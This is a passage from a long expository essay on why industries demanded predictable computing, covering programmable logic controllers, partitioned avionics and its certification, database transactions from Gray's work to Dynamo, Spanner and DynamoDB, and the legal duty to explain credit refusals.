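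DEC eventually gave customers most of what the 084 had offered. Digital Equipment Corporation's *Control Relay Translator* (1972) describes free software for writing PDP-14 programs as ladder diagrams, and by then customers could also order a rewritable memory. DEC recommended this memory for the start-up period, when programs change often, or for places without severe heat or electrical noise. Some people inside GM still liked the PDP-14. In *Memories from John Beattie*, an engineer who joined another GM division in 1972 recalls proposing one for four lines that made foam seat pads. But DEC soon left the business, and Control Engineering cites the complexity of programming the PDP-14 as a major reason.

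Other buyers did not fully trust any PLC at first. According to NSCC, some paid $50,000 or more for a complete system and still used relays for the most critical circuits, until experience convinced them that the PLC was as reliable. They paid for both kinds of control, which is fairly strong evidence that they cared about how the machine would fail.

### Personal computers, servers and AI-written programs

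PLC sales grew from nothing to more than $1 billion in little more than a decade. Ladder diagrams also lasted. Walker cites an estimate that they made up 70% of PLC programs in 2007. Michel and colleagues, whose 1970s work Walker discusses, described a weakness of these diagrams. A single rung is easy to read, but the order of operations in a large program is hard to see. Technicians tended to look only at the rungs they were repairing, and the documentation fell out of date.

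In the 1990s suppliers promoted software that ran control programs on ordinary personal computers, which were cheap and easy to connect to a company's other systems. Heavy industry has generally not accepted desktop computers as controllers, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. They tolerate less heat and vibration than programmable logic controllers, their operating systems are less stable, and systems such as Windows do not respond with consistent timing. They were used in laboratories and small plants instead.

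By the earlier calculation, a background task that occasionally stretches one 20-millisecond scan to 200 milliseconds raises the longest delay from 55 milliseconds to 235, even though the average hardly changes. Timing was probably not the only obstacle. Factories already owned PLCs, spare parts and years of working programs, and employed people who knew how to maintain them. *Programmable Logic Controllers* (Frey, 2014) still described the PLC as the primary workhorse of industrial automation since the 1970s.

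The current challenge is to the PLC's dedicated hardware more than to the way it works. Siemens, for example, now sells a version of its PLC as software that runs on a server. A buyer can keep the familiar languages and the scan cycle, but has to make sure that the server's other work never delays a scan. ABI Research's *Selecting the Right Programmable Logic Controller (PLC) Supplier for Your Manufacturing Plant* forecasts robust growth in the PLC market for the rest of the decade.

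Siemens and other suppliers also offer AI assistants that draft controller programs, although it is unclear how much of the code in working factories began this way. An engineer checks the draft and loads it before the machine starts. The PLC then runs the same rungs in the same order on every scan, so variation in the language model's answers does not reach the machine. An electrician can also trace an open contact in a rung that a model wrote. However, the weakness that Michel and colleagues described could get worse if a plant comes to rely on long programs that none of its staff wrote or have read in full.

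## Airliner computers: isolated programs and fixed schedules

A relay cabinet or an early PLC usually ran a single machine, so a fault in one seldom disturbed other machines. Airliners long used a similar arrangement, which engineers call a federated architecture. The autopilot, the autothrottle (which sets engine thrust) and the flight management system (which plans the route) each had their own computer, and these computers interacted little except to exchange data. In the 1990s manufacturers began to run several functions on one computer, an approach known as integrated modular avionics. This saved weight and money, but a fault in one program could now spread to another. The leading designs prevented this by fixing in advance which memory each program could use and when it could run.

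### The cost of separate computers

*Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the drawbacks of the federated architecture. Each function needed its own computer, usually with duplicates in case one failed. Primary flight control had at least four computers, the autopilot three and flight management two. A large airliner could carry as many as 50 processors for its major functions, and each processor needed space, power, cooling and maintenance. Even so, a single failed processor could ground the aircraft, because a spare in one function could not replace a failed processor in another.

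Separation also made the automation harder for pilots to predict. The autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, but an aircraft's speed and height depend on both. The two systems kept disrupting each other, especially in turbulence. Engineers added special modes to work around the problem, and pilots sometimes misunderstood what a mode would do. Rushby traces some of the confusion behind fatal crashes to this division of functions.

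There was a reasonable case for keeping the federated architecture, because it had been in service for years and cheaper hardware would have reduced its cost. Rushby rejects this argument because it ignores the poor coordination between functions, but the architecture already met the needs of an airline that cared only about containing faults.

### Memory and time

A program on a shared computer can harm other programs by writing into their memory. Rushby gives the example of the Phobos 1 spacecraft, lost when data from a keyboard overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. A program can also harm others by never giving up the processor.

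Partitioning is the usual protection against both. Each program runs in a partition with its own memory and share of processor time. Under Rushby's standard for good partitioning, a program must not change the behaviour or speed of a program in another partition, even if it malfunctions. A supplier can then test a program with the other partitions empty and expect the same results when they are full.

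Hardware protects memory by checking every access against a table that only the core of the operating system can change. To protect processor time, the operating system sets a timer before it starts a program. If the program has not finished when the timer runs out, an interrupt returns control to the operating system. The timer alone is not quite enough, because the interrupted program may have been halfway through using a device that others need. Rushby therefore recommends having a separate partition manage each shared device.

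Partitioning cannot protect programs when the computer they share fails. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007), a report for the FAA, describes two systems that could stand in for each other in an emergency, such as air traffic control communications and flight management. If both are on one computer and it fails, the pilot loses both. Designers still have to duplicate the hardware and decide which programs should never share a computer.

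### The Boeing 777's timetable

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, was the first airliner with a highly integrated system of this kind. Honeywell built the plane's Airplane Information Management System, which consists of cabinets of plug-in modules that share power supplies, processors and connections. The modules in a cabinet communicate over SAFEbus, a set of wires that Honeywell designed because no existing product met its requirements.

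On many shared connections, modules that are ready to send at the same moment compete, and the one with the most urgent message goes first. Hoyme and Driscoll (1993) explain in *SAFEbus* why their employer, Honeywell, avoided this. Tiny variations in when programs finish can change which modules are competing, so messages may go out in a different order each time. SAFEbus prevents this competition with a timetable that a software tool works out at design time. Each module keeps its own version in a memory that the aircraft's programs cannot reach. For each window of time, the timetable specifies whether the module should send, receive or do nothing, and where in memory the data belongs.

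The programs follow the same timetable. The processor switches programs when the timetable triggers an interrupt, rather than using a separate timer. Each program therefore reaches the same point in its execution during the same window of every cycle, and its results can go out just after it produces them.

SAFEbus's fixed schedule also makes it efficient. Every module follows a schedule that sets what is due in each window, so messages need no addresses. A 32-bit message takes 16 ticks of the clock, and the gap before the next can be as little as two ticks, so data can fill 16 of every 18 ticks, or about 89%. Hoyme and Driscoll put typical efficiency for short messages on other serial connections at 10% to 30%.

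Honeywell also planned for failures. Every module has two interface units, and each can stop the other from transmitting, so a module that starts sending nonsense is cut off. Receivers compare copies of each message and store it only if the copies match bit for bit. The cabinet keeps working if one of its two pairs of wires fails, and goes silent if both fail. Up to three reserve modules can wait to use the same window. If the main sender stays silent, the first reserve starts after a short fixed delay, the second after a longer one, and so on. The window is long enough for the latest possible start, so the rest of the timetable never moves.

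### A 100-millisecond schedule

ARINC 653, a standard first published in 1997, made a similar approach available to other manufacturers. It defines how programs in partitions interact with the operating system. The company that assembles the system writes tables that give each partition its memory, time slots and permitted messages. These tables can run to several thousand lines. By 2007, an operating system based on the standard was flying in a tanker version of the Boeing 767, and the operating system's developers were preparing it for the 787.

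Suppose three programs share a processor on a 100-millisecond cycle. Program A gets 40 ms, B gets 30, C gets 20, and 10 are spare.

```
0                   40             70        90   100 ms
|         A         |       B      |    C    |free|
```

Now suppose C gets stuck in an endless loop at 75 ms. It wastes the rest of its slot, until the timer takes the processor away at 90 ms. The operating system's health monitor looks up the prescribed response in a table, which might be to restart the program, shut it down or restart the whole computer. If C needs a 30 ms restart, it must use its own slots rather than the spare time. The restart takes all of the next slot, from 170 to 190 ms, and half of the one after that, so C cannot resume work until 280 ms. A still starts at 100 ms and B at 140 ms, as scheduled. However, they lack fresh data from C, so their designers must make sure they detect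 when C's last message is too old to use.

The drawback of this protection is idle time. If A needs only 5 ms in some cycle, the processor does nothing until B's slot begins at 40 ms. With the spare 10 ms, the processor is idle for 45% of the cycle, even if B has work waiting. A's slot must be long enough for A's slowest run, which may be rare. According to Rushby, the worst case often takes twice as long as the average on modern processors. The spare 10 ms is easier to justify because it leaves room to add a program later.

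Fixed slots can also delay an answer. If C reads its inputs at the start of its slot, a signal that arrives just after 70 ms waits until 170 ms, and C may not respond until 190 ms. The longest delay is therefore 120 ms. As with the PLC's scan, an engineer can calculate this delay before the aircraft flies. If 120 ms is too long, engineers must give C more frequent slots and rework the table.

### Priorities make better use of the processor

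Many other computers run the most urgent program first. If A finishes after 5 ms, B can start immediately and C can follow at 35 ms, so all three finish by 55 ms instead of 90. The remaining 45 ms are available for other work. An urgent signal can also interrupt a less urgent program instead of waiting for the next cycle.

It is harder to show that such a system will always meet its deadlines, because the time at which one program finishes depends on what the others do. The 69% rule mentioned earlier guarantees every deadline, but in its original form it assumes that switching between tasks takes no time and that tasks share no resources. Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions, but engineers can still get the details wrong. The Mars Pathfinder lander lost communications in 1997 because of a priority inversion, which happens when a high-priority task waits for a resource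 that a low-priority task is using, while medium-priority tasks keep the low-priority one from running. Rushby notes that a well-known remedy was available in the lander's operating system, but nobody had used it.

A program with high priority can also starve the others if it hangs or needs more time than its designer promised. Quotas can prevent this, and Rushby treats them as a legitimate alternative to fixed slots. ARINC 653 combines fixed slots with priorities. Partitions run in a fixed order, but each program can schedule its own tasks by priority inside its slot, so a mistake there harms only that program. This gives up some flexibility, so a new task that has to run every 50 ms will not fit into A, which runs only once every 100 ms.

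### What DO-178 requires

Most of the pressure for simple schedules comes from certification. The FAA accepts a document called DO-178 as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. DO-178 sorts software into levels by what could happen if it malfunctioned, from Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to Level E for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Suppliers must write down what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code and to tests, and keep records that an authority can inspect. They need more evidence for software at higher levels.

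At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The motor rung in the earlier ladder diagram has four conditions, which can combine in 16 ways, but five well-chosen tests are enough. Testing how programs interact is much harder. Three programs of ten steps each can run their steps in about 5.6 trillion orders if they can interrupt one another at any step, but in only one order if each program finishes within a fixed slot.

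Hoyme and Driscoll use the same reasoning to defend their timetable. They argue that without fixed timing, certifying one function would mean considering every combination of events and failures in all the others. A change to one function could also force the supplier to recertify the rest, which Honeywell specifically wanted to avoid.

Partitioning also saves money because, when the partitions are reliable, each program needs only the evidence appropriate to its own level. Without them, an unimportant program that can damage a Level A program needs Level A assurance too. Rushby points out that this discourages designers from adding useful extras, such as continuous self-tests or information messages for the pilot.

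Even with a static design, suppliers need to estimate the longest time a program can take, which Krodel and Romanski call "notoriously difficult" in complex systems. One reason is the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. If B replaces A's data in the cache, A runs more slowly at the start of its next slot, even though B hasn't changed A's results. Designers can empty the cache at every switch between programs, which makes programs slower but their timing more consistent, or they can allow a larger time margin. They also usually don't let highly critical programs create new tasks after start-up.

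However, DO-178 does not require fixed slots. The electrical power distribution unit on the Embraer 170 regional jet runs multiple programs on one computer and gives priority to the tasks with the shortest deadlines. By 2007 it had been in service for three years. Krodel and Romanski also found that the version of DO-178 then in use suited single-purpose computers better than shared ones and had only one objective for integration. A separate document, DO-297, has covered shared systems since 2005.

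### Airlines, Boeing and the law

Airlines had a formal role through the Airlines Electronic Engineering Committee (AEEC), which prepares standards for equipment that carriers buy. In 1991 it published ARINC 651, a design guide for shared avionics, and ARINC 653 grew out of requirements in that guide. But suppliers did much of the work on these specifications. The operating system that Honeywell developed for the 777 was a precursor of the ARINC 653 interface, and the committee's draft standard for cabinet connections was SAFEbus. The committee may have wanted fixed timing for its own reasons, or it may simply have adopted a design that already worked.

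Boeing set an ambitious target for the number of days a 777 could keep flying after a failure before anyone had to repair it. This was a demand for predictability, since an airline could keep the aircraft on schedule until it reached a maintenance base instead of cancelling a flight to repair it. But the target was mainly a reason to have spare modules and good fault detection. A computer that ran programs by priority could have met it too.

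The demand for fixed timing came mostly from the need for certification. Hoyme and Driscoll report that Honeywell's studies and its work with the FAA showed that strict deterministic control was the best way to guarantee partitioning. The FAA did not prescribe a fixed schedule, but having one made it easier to produce the evidence the FAA required. DO-178 is formally guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method, but few would want to spend years persuading the FAA to accept it.

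This is therefore weaker evidence of buyer demand than the General Motors case. Airlines and Boeing wanted shared computers because they were lighter, cheaper and easier to keep in service. The law required them to keep the protection that separate computers had provided, and fixed schedules were an economical way to meet both demands. Airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, but it is hard to say how much idle processor time they would have tolerated if certification had not been compulsory. Rushby mentions proposals to run autopilots for small private aircraft on Windows NT, an ordinary office operating system, which suggests that some cost-conscious customers would have accepted much less assurance.

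### Several cores on one chip

Modern processors have several cores, which can run different programs at the same time. The cores usually share memory and often part of the cache, so a fixed schedule for each core is no longer enough. Suppose A normally needs 30 ms, including 10 ms waiting for memory. If a program on another core triples that wait, A needs 50 ms and overruns its 40 ms slot. This breaks Rushby's rule that one partition must not slow another, even though the other program has not touched A's data or used its core.

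European regulators issued guidance on multicore processors in 2022, and American regulators issued closely matching guidance in 2024. Applicants have to identify how cores can interfere with one another and show that they have controlled the effects. A designer can limit how much memory traffic each core generates, run the programs that generate the most traffic at different times, or turn off all but one core. The last option requires the simplest evidence but wastes most of the chip.

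### Machine learning and the problem of evidence

Machine learning appeals to aircraft makers because it can do things that are hard to program by hand. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* gives the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics supplier, which would have to get such systems certified.

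A typical neural network can fit into a fixed time slot because it does the same number of calculations for every image of a given size. It can also be deterministic once its numbers no longer change, although EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards group, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The main obstacle is that an engineer cannot trace a requirement to particular lines of code in a trained network. As the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators, a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training.

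Under the agency's approach, called "learning assurance", a supplier has to show that the training data were correct and represented the conditions the aircraft will meet, that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would at first accept models trained on labelled examples only below the two highest assurance levels, A and B. It would accept models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D. The agency did not yet have suitable methods for checking some of the hardest requirements, and it plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

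The same paper reports that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which relies on facts and rules that people write down. Most applicants still proposed learning systems, and the paper gives no numbers. But the regulator noticed suppliers changing their approach in response to this pressure before any detailed rules for AI existed.

Those rules are still incomplete. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the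 general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that act with little or no human involvement.

The industry's standard for machine learning is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify machine-learning systems with confidence.

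The first version of the standard will not allow an aircraft's model to learn in flight. The Air Current reports that it will cover only "frozen" models, whose numbers stay fixed after training, and only those trained on labelled examples. This is not a permanent legal ban, but suppliers would have no agreed way to certify a model that keeps learning. Engineers test a particular model, and every change to it in flight would make their results less relevant. Reinforcement learning is a separate question, because a supplier can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before installation. EUROCAE plans to report on the gaps in that area by mid-2027. Airlines can still send flight data to the supplier to train a better model on the ground, but the new version will need its own assurance before it flies.

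## Business databases: transactions and the systems that tried to do without them

Engineers can schedule an airliner's programs because they know in advance which ones will run, but a bank can't schedule its customers' requests, so its computers have to take them in whatever order they arrive and still keep accurate records. Since the 1970s most business databases have relied on transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. In the 2000s some large web companies built databases without this protection, mainly to keep working during failures and to handle more data, but programmers and customers then asked for it back.

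### Four guarantees

Jim Gray, who did much of the early work on transactions, traced the idea to contract law in *The Transaction Concept* (1981). In a contract, the parties negotiate and then make a deal that binds all of them or none. Gray listed three properties of transactions. Atomicity means that all of a transaction's changes happen or none do. Consistency means that a transaction leaves the database satisfying its rules, such as the rule that total debits equal total credits. Durability means that once the system has committed a transaction, or confirmed it as final, no failure can erase it. In 1983 Theo Haerder and Andreas Reuter added isolation, which means that transactions running at the same time cannot read one another's unfinished changes, and coined the acronym ACID for the four properties.

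These guarantees do not make a database deterministic from a customer's point of view. If two people try to book the last seat on a flight, the guarantees ensure that the airline will not sell it twice, but either person may get it, depending on whose request arrives a fraction of a second earlier.

Transaction guarantees do not ensure that the data is correct. If a clerk types $5,000 instead of $500, the books still balance. Gray's remedy is a compensating transaction, a second entry that corrects the first without deleting it.

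### An invoice and a power cut

When a company invoices a customer for $500, its accounting program must debit receivables, the account for what customers owe, and credit sales. If the power fails after only the debit is saved, the books show that the customer owes $500 but have no record of the sale. Posting the invoice again would record the sale but leave receivables $500 too high.

A log solves this problem. It is a separate file to which the database only adds records, and the record of a change must be safely in the log before the database overwrites the account. Here the power fails when the database has overwritten receivables but not sales:

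```
1  T1  begin
2  T1  receivables   old 12,000   new 12,500
3  T1  sales         old 80,000   new 80,500
       (receivables now 12,500 on disc; power fails)
4  T1  abort         old values restored
5  T2  begin
6  T2  receivables   old 12,000   new 12,500
7  T2  sales         old 80,000   new 80,500
8  T2  commit
```

When the machine restarts, the database finds no commit record for T1, so it restores the old values and adds record 4. Sales had not changed on the disc, so rewriting 80,000 does no harm. The clerk then posts the invoice again, as T2.

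If the power fails just after record 8, before the new sales figure reaches the disc, the database has to finish posting the invoice, because the clerk may already have received confirmation that it went through. The database copies the new values from the log and sets sales to 80,500. The commit record is a single entry that is either in the log or not, so the invoice can never stay half posted.

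The power can also fail during the recovery, so Gray requires each repair to be safe to repeat. Writing 12,000 twice has the same effect as writing it once, whereas subtracting $500 twice would create a new error.

Some actions cannot be undone by restoring an old value. A cash machine cannot take back banknotes, so in Gray's design the database records the instruction to dispense cash in the log and carries it out only after the transaction commits.

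An auditor can see from the log that the first attempt failed, that the database reversed it and that the second attempt succeeded. Gray cites a similar old rule of bookkeeping, that accountants never alter the books but add a correcting entry. Early computer systems followed the rule too, partly because it was good accounting practice and partly because writing a new tape was easier than rewriting the old one. Discs let programs overwrite the old figures, but the log kept a record of them. A recovery log shows what changed but not why, and many systems reuse its space after a backup, so it is not a full audit trail. Accounting programs therefore also keep a journal with the user's name and the invoice number, which they update in the same transaction as the accounts.

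### Banks, airlines and Tandem

Early demand came from businesses with many clerks working on the same records. According to Gray, by 1981 the largest airlines and banks each had about 10,000 terminals and about 100 transactions in progress at any instant. Most transactions lasted a second or two.

Gray had developed his methods at IBM, on an experimental database called System R. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, by Gray, McJones and colleagues, describes how application programs could commit a transaction, abort it or undo part of it. A rival design kept every past value of every record with the time at which it applied, so an accountant could ask what the books had looked like at the end of the year. Gray thought the approach valid, but an early version was expected to perform poorly, which had discouraged most people who looked at it. He concluded that the two designs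 were more alike inside than they seemed, since a log with times in it is a history of past values.

Gray wrote the 1981 paper at Tandem, which sold computers with duplicate parts to customers who needed them to keep running. A typical disc failed about once a year and took an hour to repair or replace. If two discs held the same data and failed independently, both would be down at the same time about once in three thousand years. Gray's more realistic estimate was 800 years, so a system with eight pairs would lose a pair about once a century. Customers who bought two discs to store one disc's data were paying for reliability.

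Duplicate hardware did not make programs easy to write. When one processor failed, its backup had to continue from exactly the right point, a task Gray calls delicate. With transactions, a programmer only had to mark where each one began and ended, and the system would undo unfinished work and start again. Convenience for programmers was therefore part of the case for transactions from the start.

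Benchmarks then came to require that products provide these guarantees. In 1985 Gray and others published DebitCredit, a speed test modelled on a bank teller's work. A supplier could get a better score by leaving out some of the protection, and rival companies accused one another of bending the rules. In 1988 a group of suppliers founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, appeared in 1989 and required every supplier to run tests of all four ACID properties, though the council acknowledged in a later specification that no finite series of tests can prove them fully. Although sellers founded the council, they would have had little reason to test the guarantees if their customers had not cared about them.

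### What Sarbanes-Oxley added

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

The Act does not require a particular database, but auditors who rely on a figure from a computer need to know who could have changed it. They therefore test who has access to the accounting system and who approves changes to its programs. Companies responded by buying software that records such changes and separates certain duties, so that one employee cannot both create a supplier and pay it.

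Transactions were more than 25 years old when Sarbanes-Oxley passed, so the Act cannot explain why businesses adopted them. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act had also required listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate controls since 1977. Sarbanes-Oxley probably made it harder to give up transactions for financial records, because a company would have had to persuade its auditor that some other method kept the accounts complete. The Act also dealt with false entries, which transactions do not prevent. WorldCom's managers recorded ordinary running costs as investments, and because entries like that can balance, a database with all four guarantees would have committed them.

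### Amazon's case for doing without

Amazon had good reasons to give up some of these guarantees. It ran tens of thousands of servers, and some were always failing. According to *Amazon's Dynamo* (All Things Distributed, 2007), a paper by Amazon engineers, customers had to be able to fill their shopping carts even if tornadoes were destroying data centres. The engineers built the Dynamo database to make this possible.

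Their argument starts with a broken connection. Suppose a database keeps one copy of its data in Virginia and another in Oregon, and the link between them fails. When a customer's change reaches Oregon, the database must either refuse it, which keeps the copies identical but turns the customer away, or accept it and let the copies differ until the link returns. A bank may prefer to refuse the change, but a shop that refuses loses a sale.

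Amazon had also found that databases with ACID guarantees tended to be unavailable more often. Many of the company's services only needed to look up one item at a time, such as a customer's preferences or a best-seller list. A traditional database required expensive hardware and skilled staff to support functions these services did not use.

Amazon also needed predictable speed. Building one web page typically took requests to more than 150 services. If each service independently answers on time 99.9% of the time, all 150 do so for only 86% of pages. Amazon therefore set targets for the slowest requests rather than for averages. Services that used Dynamo typically required it to complete 99.9% of reads and writes within 300 milliseconds.

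Dynamo usually kept three copies of each item. A write succeeded once two copies had confirmed it, and a read waited for two copies to respond. If each copy is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, a write that needs all three copies succeeds 97% of the time. Requiring only two copies raises that to 99.97%, and requiring only one raises it to 99.9999%.

If each write reaches two of three copies and each read consults two, every read should include at least one copy with the latest write. Dynamo did not strictly enforce this overlap. If one of the usual machines was down, the next healthy machine took its place and passed the data back later, so a read could miss a recent change.

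Over about two years, Dynamo successfully answered 99.9995% of applications' requests and lost no data. During one 24-hour period, 99.94% of the shopping-cart service's requests found exactly one version of the cart. Multiple versions usually came from automated programs changing the same cart at the same time, rather than from failures.

Dynamo was therefore also a response to a demand for predictability. The teams that used it wanted to know that a write would succeed and how long it would take. In return, they accepted that a read might not show the latest data.

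### Two copies of a cart and of a bank account

Dynamo offers eventual consistency, meaning every change eventually reaches every copy, but with no fixed limit on how long that takes during a failure. "Consistency" here means the copies agree, whereas in ACID it means the data satisfy the database's rules.

Suppose a shopping cart containing a book is stored in two copies, and the link between them fails. The customer adds a lamp, and the request reaches only the first copy. The customer then removes the book, but this request reaches only the second copy, which is now empty. When the link returns, the version histories show that neither copy is an older form of the other, so Dynamo passes both to the shopping-cart program to merge. The merged cart keeps the lamp, but the deleted book reappears. The engineers accepted this because the customer can delete the book again before paying.

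The same method is dangerous for a bank account. Some Dynamo users settled conflicts by keeping the later write, which here gives the following result:

| Event | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Link fails | $100 | $100 |
| Customer withdraws $80 through the first copy | $20 | $100 |
| Customer withdraws $70 through the second copy | $20 | $30 |
| Link returns and the later write wins | $30 | $30 |

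Each withdrawal looked valid at the location where it was made, but the bank has now paid out $150 from an account that held $100, and its records show $30 left. A program that added up the withdrawals would reach the correct balance of −$50, but only after the bank had paid out the money. The programmer has to foresee how copies of each kind of data might diverge and decide how to merge them.

### Why Google built Spanner and F1

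Google's programmers had a similar problem with Bigtable, a large storage system that could not change several rows in one transaction. Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2012) report in *Spanner* that this led to frequent complaints. At least 300 applications at Google, including Gmail and Calendar, used another system, Megastore, although it was relatively slow. Their programmers chose it because its data were simpler to manage and it updated copies in different data centres together. This is some of the best evidence that users wanted predictable data, since they accepted a slower system to get it. It is not clear how many would have accepted the slower system for the matching copies alone.

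Spanner was Google's attempt to offer transactions across data centres worldwide. Its first user was the advertising business, which built a database called F1 on top of it. The old advertising database ran on MySQL, a conventional system with transactions, and engineers had divided the customers' data among many machines by hand. The last time they redivided it, the work took more than two years and involved dozens of teams.

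According to Corbett and colleagues, the advertising team chose Spanner because it divided the data automatically, switched to another copy when a machine failed, and had strong transactions. The need for strong transactions ruled out other NoSQL systems, a loose term for databases that had dropped features of traditional ones to handle more data. Shute, Vingralek and colleagues, who were members of the team, add in *F1* (2013) that the database held financial data and had to be accurate. They also write that in every eventually consistent system they had seen at Google, developers spent a significant part of their time on complicated, error-prone code to deal with data that might be out of date.

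The strong guarantees made each write slower. To commit a transaction, F1 needed agreement between distant data centres, which took 50 to 150 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds per commit, at most 20 transactions a second can update the same record one after another. Spanner also gives every transaction a timestamp, using atomic clocks and satellite signals to keep clock uncertainty generally below 10 milliseconds. It waits until that uncertainty has passed, so a transaction that starts after another has finished always gets a later timestamp.

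Google's engineers hid most of the delay by storing each advertiser's data together and fetching many records at once, so the web pages that advertisers used were no slower than before. Corbett and colleagues preferred to let programmers fix slow transactions when they became a problem, "rather than always coding around the lack of transactions".

F1 also improved the record of changes. Under the old system, application programs wrote the history, which missed changes made by hand or with certain scripts. F1 saves the values before and after each change as part of the transaction. An auditor would find this useful, but Shute and colleagues say the most common use was to notify other programs of changes, such as a new advertisement that needed approval.

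The advertising business had used transactions on MySQL all along, so this was not simply a return to them, although it had lost some of their protection when it moved some data to Bigtable to save space. The team refused to give up transactions to gain scale. Compatibility with its existing programs must have been part of the reason, since hundreds of applications shared the database.

### DynamoDB and MongoDB

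Amazon's own engineers often avoided Dynamo, but mainly because each team had to run its own installation and become expert in it (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022, *Amazon DynamoDB*). Many teams preferred services that Amazon managed for them, even when Dynamo's functions suited them better.

In 2012 Amazon launched DynamoDB, a public service named after Dynamo that shares little of its design. One copy of each item acts as leader and handles all the writes, so customers no longer have to merge conflicting versions. For each read, a customer can ask the leader for the latest value or accept a possibly older one from any copy.

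Amazon added transactions to DynamoDB in 2018. *Distributed Transactions at Scale in Amazon DynamoDB* (Idziorek, Keyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that customers asked for all four guarantees across multiple items and tables, instead of the limited transactions that earlier systems provided. The paper gives the example of a bookshop that has to check that a customer exists, mark a book as sold and create the order. If any step fails, none of them should take effect.

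Writing one item in a transaction takes about four times as long as an ordinary write, and reading one takes nearly twice as long as an ordinary read. Ordinary requests skip the extra steps, so customers who do not need transactions are not slowed by them. Amazon also requires customers to send the whole transaction as a single request. A traditional database lets a program open a transaction and do other work before committing, but this ties up machines that other customers share and makes their response times harder to predict.

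MongoDB, a popular database that stores related data together in documents, followed a similar path. It could already change a single document atomically, and in 2018 it added transactions across several documents. In 2019 it extended these transactions to data spread over several groups of machines. Its documentation still advises developers to keep related data in one document where they can, because that is faster.

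### Auditors, customers or programmers

The evidence that programmers wanted transactions is strong. Google's engineers complained in writing about the work that weaker guarantees created, and DynamoDB's customers, mostly developers, asked for transactions. But these accounts come from companies that now sell the databases, so they have a reason to stress the demand for transactions.

The direct evidence that auditors had influence is much weaker. Financial data mattered to Google's advertising team, but the reasons it gave were accurate data and less work for developers, not an auditor's request. Auditors may have had more influence indirectly, because accounting rules had shaped what businesses expected of their records long before businesses stored them on disc.

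Convenience and predictability are hard to separate as motives here. Programmers found eventual consistency inconvenient because they could not tell which version of the data their code would receive. Similarly, an electrician who could read a ladder diagram had an advantage over one who had to wait for the supplier.

The main rival explanation is that technology improved. In *Dynamo, DynamoDB, and Aurora DSQL*, Brooker (2025) argues that several of the Dynamo paper's claims no longer hold. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells the two newer databases in the title. He agrees that databases with ACID guarantees were often unavailable in the mid-2000s, but says many are now highly available. Faster storage, better networks and better methods of copying data have made it less useful to compromise on those guarantees, and both newer databases respond faster than Dynamo did.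 This explains how suppliers could offer transactions without giving up too much speed or availability, but not why customers asked for them or why teams at Google put up with Megastore when it was slow.

### Where older data are good enough

Weaker consistency is still sensible when a slightly old answer does little harm. A best-seller list can be a minute out of date, and a shop can correct a cart before the customer pays. Brooker notes that DynamoDB's eventually consistent reads are cheaper and faster. For tables with copies in several regions, Amazon still offers a last-write-wins mode alongside a stricter one.

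Even F1's ordinary queries read the database as it stood 5 to 10 seconds earlier, which lets any nearby copy answer without waiting. But all the data in an answer comes from the same instant. A report on the $500 invoice would show either both the debit and the credit or neither, so an accountant could rely on the totals even though they were a few seconds old.

Some work takes too long for a single transaction. Gray gives the example of a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel over several days. No airline will keep its records locked while the customer chooses a hotel, so each booking has to be a separate transaction whose result everyone can see. If the customer cancels the trip, the agent must cancel each booking. Gray suggested that the system keep a list of these cancellations and run them automatically. If a step could not be undone automatically, the system could send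 a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

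## Credit scoring: models that must give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the detailed rules that implement it, require American lenders to tell consumers why they were refused credit. Most lenders use a statistical model to predict whether an applicant will repay, so they need one that can supply reasons as well as predictions. The same banks had no such duty when they began using neural networks to detect card fraud in the 1990s, so the industry offers a comparison between models used with and without a duty to explain decisions to the public.

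### What a refused applicant is entitled to know

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, citing internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

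The lender must tell the applicant which factors counted against them, but need not explain how or why they did, or how much each one mattered. A notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

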